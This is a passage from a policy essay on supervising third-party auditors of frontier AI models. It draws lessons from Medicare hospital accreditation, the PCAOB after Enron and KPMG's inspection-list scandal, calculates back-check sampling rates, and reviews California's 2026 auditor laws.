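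A clean audit should therefore count only as evidence that the company took care, and victims should be able to rebut it with evidence of their own. A legislature could go further and tell courts to presume that the company took care if a public body had assigned the auditor, set the pass mark and confirmed that the auditor saw everything the auditor asked to see. None of the audits under the Accord would meet those conditions. A company should lose the presumption if it withheld relevant information, changed the model significantly after the audit or ignored a later warning.

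## Licensing and inspecting the auditors

A lawsuit can punish a careless auditor only after someone has been harmed. A government can act sooner by deciding who may audit, repeating some of the auditors' work and removing those who do it badly. The US has supervised the auditors of hospitals and listed companies this way for decades. Supervisors in both fields found a lot of poor auditing, and they have recently lost some of their means of detecting it.

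### Private accreditors and Medicare

Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, pays only hospitals that meet federal health and safety conditions. State inspectors can check whether a hospital meets them, or the hospital can pay a private accreditor, whose approval counts as meeting them. In 2021, 82% of hospitals used a private accreditor, according to the *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. Most used the Joint Commission, a non-profit.

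CMS approves each accreditor for up to six years, after comparing its standards with the federal ones and reviewing its procedures, staff and finances. Until 2010, the Joint Commission's hospital programme didn't need this approval because the statute gave it special status.

CMS also checked the accreditors' work through validation surveys. State inspectors fully re-inspected a sample of facilities within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. The table shows the results for the 2019 fiscal year, the last full year of these surveys. A deficiency counts as serious if it substantially limits the facility's ability to provide adequate care or affects patients' health and safety.

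| Type of facility | Re-inspected | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor had missed one | Missed, as a share of all re-inspected | Missed, as a share of those with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
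| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

Accreditors of hospitals and of home health agencies both missed at least one serious problem at seven out of eight facilities where state inspectors found any. But the "disparity rate" that CMS publishes, shown in the fifth column, is five times higher for hospitals, because inspectors found serious problems at only eight home health agencies. An AI regulator that published only a disparity rate could conclude that its auditors were doing well when the models they audited had few serious problems to miss.

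The figures somewhat exaggerate the accreditors' failures. An accreditor's inspection that found four serious problems but missed a fifth counts as a miss. Problems can also arise between the two visits, and state inspectors make mistakes too. Some of the missed problems concerned buildings, such as fire safety, but in 2019 and early 2020 accreditors missed other serious health and safety problems about as often. On the other hand, the figures leave out any problem that both inspections missed.

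Accreditors averaged 85% to 99% between 2017 and 2019 on CMS's other performance measures, such as sending letters on time and keeping a database up to date. CMS later recognised that these measures were administrative and didn't assess how well accreditors carried out inspections.

### Do accredited hospitals do better?

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) compared accredited hospitals with those that state agencies inspected. It used the records of about 4.2 million Medicare patients at 4,400 hospitals, 3,337 of them accredited.

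Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days of admission to an accredited hospital, compared with 10.6% at a state-inspected one. That difference didn't meet the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance. Readmissions within 30 days were slightly but significantly lower at accredited hospitals (22.4% compared with 23.2%). For six common types of surgery, death rates were the same (2.4%) and readmission rates didn't differ significantly. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher.

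This study compared privately accredited hospitals with publicly inspected ones, and both groups had to meet Medicare's conditions. The result suggests that private inspection worked about as well as public inspection, at least for these outcomes, which is mildly encouraging for delegation. People often cite the study as evidence against accreditation, but it didn't include uninspected hospitals. The hospitals also weren't randomly assigned to their inspectors, and the analysis could adjust only for measurable differences between them.

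Research on accreditation in general is somewhat more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five found no benefit, and none found overall harm. The studies that linked accreditation to lower death rates covered only two schemes, the Joint Commission's and a Danish one.

A frontier AI regulator will have much less data for comparing auditors than a hospital regulator has. Hospitals produce millions of outcomes a year, so a difference of less than one percentage point is visible, but AI catastrophes would be too rare for anyone to compare auditors by counting them.

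### The accreditors' consulting businesses

Some accreditors also sell hospitals practice inspections and advice on how to pass the real ones. After a newspaper investigation in 2017, CMS asked the public whether this was a conflict of interest. About half of the 128 comments said it wasn't, and most of those came from accreditors and facilities that used the consulting.

CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a final rule published on 16 June, limits the consulting that accreditors can sell to the facilities they inspect. From 16 June 2027, an accreditor may not sell consulting to a facility before its first inspection, in the 12 months before a repeat inspection, or in response to a complaint. Most facilities have a three-year inspection cycle, so the accreditor can still sell them consulting for two years out of three. The rule also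 bars an accreditor's owners and employees from involvement in inspecting any facility in which they or their close relatives have an interest.

CMS justifies the limits partly by calling regulating healthcare providers through accreditation an "inherently governmental function". The procurement rules on such functions don't apply, because the hospitals hire the accreditors and Congress has authorised the arrangement.

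### Watching the accreditor instead of repeating its work

CMS suspended its repeat inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. The June 2026 rule phases them out to reduce the burden on hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association. State staff will instead accompany accreditors on their visits and compare the number of Medicare conditions that the accreditor examines with the number it should have examined. If it examines 75 out of 100, its "process disparity rate" is 25%.

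CMS will require accreditors with poor scores to submit a correction plan, which it will make public, according to a CMS fact sheet (2026). Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, introduced the rule by asking "who watches the watchmen?" and answering "we do", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting*.

An observer may see why an accreditor missed a fire door, for example because nobody on the team walked down that corridor, while a repeat inspection shows only that the door was missed. But accreditors will probably work more carefully with an official in the room. The new score also measures whether they looked for a problem, not whether they found it. The back-checks in Gujarat avoided both weaknesses because they repeated some of the readings, and auditors didn't know which ones would be repeated. An AI regulator could usefully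 send observers to an audit, but only in addition to repeating some of the tests.

### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the accounting board

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from selling it other services.

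At that time American accounting firms inspected one another. A few weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen published a favourable review of its auditing practice by Deloitte, one of its main rivals. Firms that review each other have reason to be lenient, since each will later be reviewed itself.

In 2002 Congress replaced this system for the auditors of listed companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board is a non-profit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. Fees from listed companies and brokers pay for it. The board registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, and can fine or expel firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. The law that created the board also barred auditors from selling most kinds of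 consulting to the companies they audit.

#### What the inspectors find

The board's inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the files and question the team. They judge whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion, but they don't redo the audit. They found too little evidence in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and in 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

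An auditor can approve correct accounts on thin evidence, so these rates don't mean that 39% of company accounts were wrong. They also don't describe the average audit, because inspectors mostly pick audits that look risky. Still, the rates are high for an industry that had been inspected for two decades.

#### Does inspection improve audits?

Inspecting auditors probably improves their audits, though researchers have had to rely on indirect measures of quality. For years, some foreign governments refused to let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect auditors in their countries, even those with clients listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal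 controls, and their clients appeared to manipulate earnings less.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after inspections began, which suggests investors trusted the figures more. Inspection may also have driven out some bad auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market in the years after the 2002 law, and that they tended to be of lower quality than the firms that stayed.

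Inspection is one of the better-supported remedies for poor auditing, but it works only if auditors can't predict what inspectors will look at. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, partly from a board employee who hoped for a job at KPMG. KPMG used the lists to review and improve the audit files before the inspections. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty.

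#### Removing a large auditor

Andersen's employees shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen soon stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed and its clients had moved to the four remaining large firms.

An audit firm is harder to threaten when few others can do its work. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had helped clients evade tax, prosecutors agreed to defer the charges, and many observers thought they were afraid of reducing the four large audit firms to three. An AI regulator would face this problem from the start. If only two organisations can test a model for biological risks, both know that the regulator would struggle to do without either. It needs smaller penalties that it would be willing to use, such as barring a particular lead auditor,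 suspending a firm from one type of test, or making it repeat an audit at its own expense.

#### The board since 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and given its work to the SEC. The board survived because the Senate's rules adviser decided that the provision didn't belong in a budget bill. Its chair, Erica Williams, left in July at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC then approved a 2026 budget for the board that was about 9% smaller than the previous year's, with large pay cuts for board members, and named a new board chairman in January 2026.

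Supporters of these changes argue that the board duplicates the SEC's work and costs too much. They may be right that the SEC could inspect auditors itself. But several people want to create a similar board for AI, so this board's experience still matters. A political majority can weaken an inspectorate that an earlier majority created after a scandal, and a new AI inspectorate wouldn't have a scandal like Enron that legislators could point to as the reason it exists.

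### How many audits to re-check

Hospital and accounting regulators re-check only a small share of audits. CMS, for example, repeated about 7% of accreditors' hospital inspections in 2019. A small sample can work well when there are many audits, but it works badly for frontier AI, where there are few.

Suppose auditors complete 40 audits a year, 8 of them are bad, and a regulator re-checks 4 at random. The first audit it picks is good with a probability of 32 in 40. If so, 31 of the remaining 39 are good, and so on. The chance that all four are good is:

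32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37 ≈ 0.39

The regulator therefore has about a 61% chance of finding at least one bad audit if it re-checks a tenth of them. It will also learn something about the whole market within a few years, as results accumulate.

Now suppose there are 6 audits a year, one for each company that signed the Accord, and 1 is bad. The share of bad audits is about the same as before. If the regulator re-checks one audit, it has a 17% chance of finding the bad one. Re-checking three raises the chance to 50%, and re-checking five raises it to 83%. If the regulator instead checks a different company each year, it might take six years to reach the bad audit, long after the company had replaced the model.

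This assumes that a re-check always exposes a bad audit. If it does so only 80% of the time, re-checking one audit in six has a 13% chance of finding the bad one, and re-checking all six has an 80% chance.

To deter the auditor protecting $10 million of income in the earlier example, the penalty would have to exceed $60 million if the chance of detection were 17%, and $12.5 million if it were 80%.

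CMS doesn't calculate a disparity rate for an accreditor with fewer than five repeat inspections in a year, because the result would be statistically meaningless. An AI auditor with one or two frontier clients would never reach five, so a regulator can't rank frontier auditors by their error rates. The regulator has to examine each audit closely enough to judge it on its own.

With so few frontier companies, nearly every audit needs a back-check, but the regulator can limit the expense by repeating only some of the tests. If an auditor misreported 5 of 50 tests, repeating 10 at random would catch at least one of the five about 69% of the time. If the auditor misreported only one test, the chance would be 20%, so the regulator should always repeat the few tests on which the conclusion depends and choose the rest at random. The company will know that a back-check is coming, but neither it nor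 the auditor should know which other tests the regulator will repeat.

### Proposals for supervising AI auditors

#### An "auditor of auditors"

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting board. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want the organisations that evaluate AI to set up an accreditation programme, with several tiers of certification and endorsements for specialities. Companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for public studies of how good the audits are.

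Endorsements by speciality make sense because a firm that is good at checking policies may know nothing about viruses. Having evaluators set up their own accreditation programme is riskier. It could start quickly, which helps when companies have to hire auditors this month. But if the evaluators also ran it, they would be judging one another, much as accounting firms did before Enron, in a field where nearly everyone knows everyone else. The programme would be safer if it were temporary, with a set date for a public body to take over.

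An AI inspectorate would need to run tests itself, whereas the accounting board's inspectors mostly read files. Files can show that an auditor did too little work, but they are less likely to reveal that a test was too easy. The inspectorate would therefore need access to the version of the model that the auditor tested. Companies change and retire models quickly, so the law should make them preserve that version until the inspectorate has finished checking the audit.

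#### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the targets, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that fell short.

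Licensing private regulators is attractive where the government can measure the outcome. With self-driving cars, it could count the crashes of each regulator's clients and revoke the licenses of the worst regulators. But for a risk like an AI-assisted epidemic, the first clear evidence that a regulator was too lenient might be the epidemic itself. Until then, companies could move to the most lenient regulator, as drivers did with New York's garages.

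How the government pays private regulators matters too. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han use game theory to model a market for private regulators. They warn against paying regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour. Companies would learn to behave just well enough that they weren't worth catching, and regulators would then have little reason to invest in better methods. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. This requires the government to detect what regulators miss, so even a regulatory market needs back-checks.

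#### California's laws of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. CIO Dive describes the bills as a framework for independent evaluation, but neither requires companies to hire an auditor. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required yearly audits.

The first law, SB 813, lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating these organisations and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests they propose to use. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, poor records, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses. The company being assessed may pay the auditor at market rates, but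 the fee can't depend on the result.

The second, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody outside the register may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California from that date. Auditors must give the state specified information about themselves, pay a yearly fee and avoid interests that would impair their independence. They can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors, remove them or refer them to the attorney general. The state's accountancy board investigates auditors who are licensed accountants.

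SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the register follows that definition, firms that check a company's published safety procedures may have to register, while firms that only test whether a model can help make a weapon may not. That would be a mistake, because it would exempt the firms whose errors are more dangerous.

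SB 813 changed a lot before it was signed. The law firm Pillsbury suggested that an early version might give certified developers a defence in court. The signed law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, which is close to the rule that victims need. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a later version would have created a state commission to write standards for judging AI models. The standards would have had a minimum level based on existing law and an advanced level based on emerging best practice. The signed law has no such commission, so California will have criteria for auditors, but each auditor can propose its own way of measuring whether a model is safe.

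Some objections to the laws are stronger than others:

- Companies can ignore them. A developer with weak safeguards can decline an audit, or hire a lenient auditor who meets the criteria. This is the most serious objection.
- The state doesn't re-check anything. Designated auditors must report each year on their methods, funding and governance, but SB 813 doesn't set up any back-checks. The agency could spend years reviewing well-written reports, as CMS did with accreditors' letters.
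- They start late. The Accord's deadline for hiring auditors comes a year before California's deadline for its criteria and two before the register opens.
- The industry may shape the criteria. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Fathom, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) names as the bill's source, also has a contributor among Brundage's co-authors. The engineers know things that officials need to learn, so excluding them would be worse than publishing what they ask for.
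- Audits cost money. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), from a US Commerce Department agency, records this argument against compulsory audits and cites a business group's estimate of hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Desai also worries that smaller developers couldn't afford an expensive process. That is a fair reason to exempt small companies, but a frontier developer would hardly notice the cost.

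The laws are still useful. A public register will show who does this work and who has been removed, and the agency will have to define independence, which the Accord does not do.

### A checklist for third-party programmes

In 2012 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, adopted a recommendation on private compliance checks, *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance*. It advises agencies to consult existing guidance, such as that of the federal standards institute, and to compare using a private programme with checking compliance themselves. It also covers how to design and oversee such a programme. The table adapts this advice into questions for AI oversight.

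| Question | Hospital accreditation | Company auditing | California's 2026 laws | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials compare private work with their own? | Yes, because state inspectors still examine some hospitals | Hardly, because private firms do nearly all audits | No, unless the state starts testing models | Only where federal testers examine the same model |
| Who decides which auditors are competent? | CMS | The accounting board, with state licensing boards | The Government Operations Agency, for designated auditors | Each company |
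| May auditors sell advice to those they audit? | Yes, with limits from June 2027 | Mostly not | Only if it doesn't impair their independence | The Accord has no rule |
| Who re-checks the work? | State inspectors until 2020; observers under the new rule | The board, mainly by reading files | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can remove a bad auditor? | CMS | The board and the SEC | The agency | Each company, which can also remove a good one |

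Before delegating audits, it is worth considering whether the government could do the work itself, though officials often skip this step because they have already decided that they lack the staff. In Medicare, when state inspectors find a serious deficiency at an accredited hospital, CMS moves the hospital from its accreditor's supervision to the state's until it fixes the problem. CMS can do this only because the states still have inspectors. A government with no testers of its own would have to leave an AI company with the auditor that had just failed, or with no auditor at all.

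California could fix part of the re-checking problem without a new law. SB 813 lets the agency write the criteria for designation and makes poor documentation a ground for suspension. The agency could therefore require designated auditors to keep their prompts, logs and test environments so that somebody else could repeat the tests. The agency would still need the company's permission to use the model.
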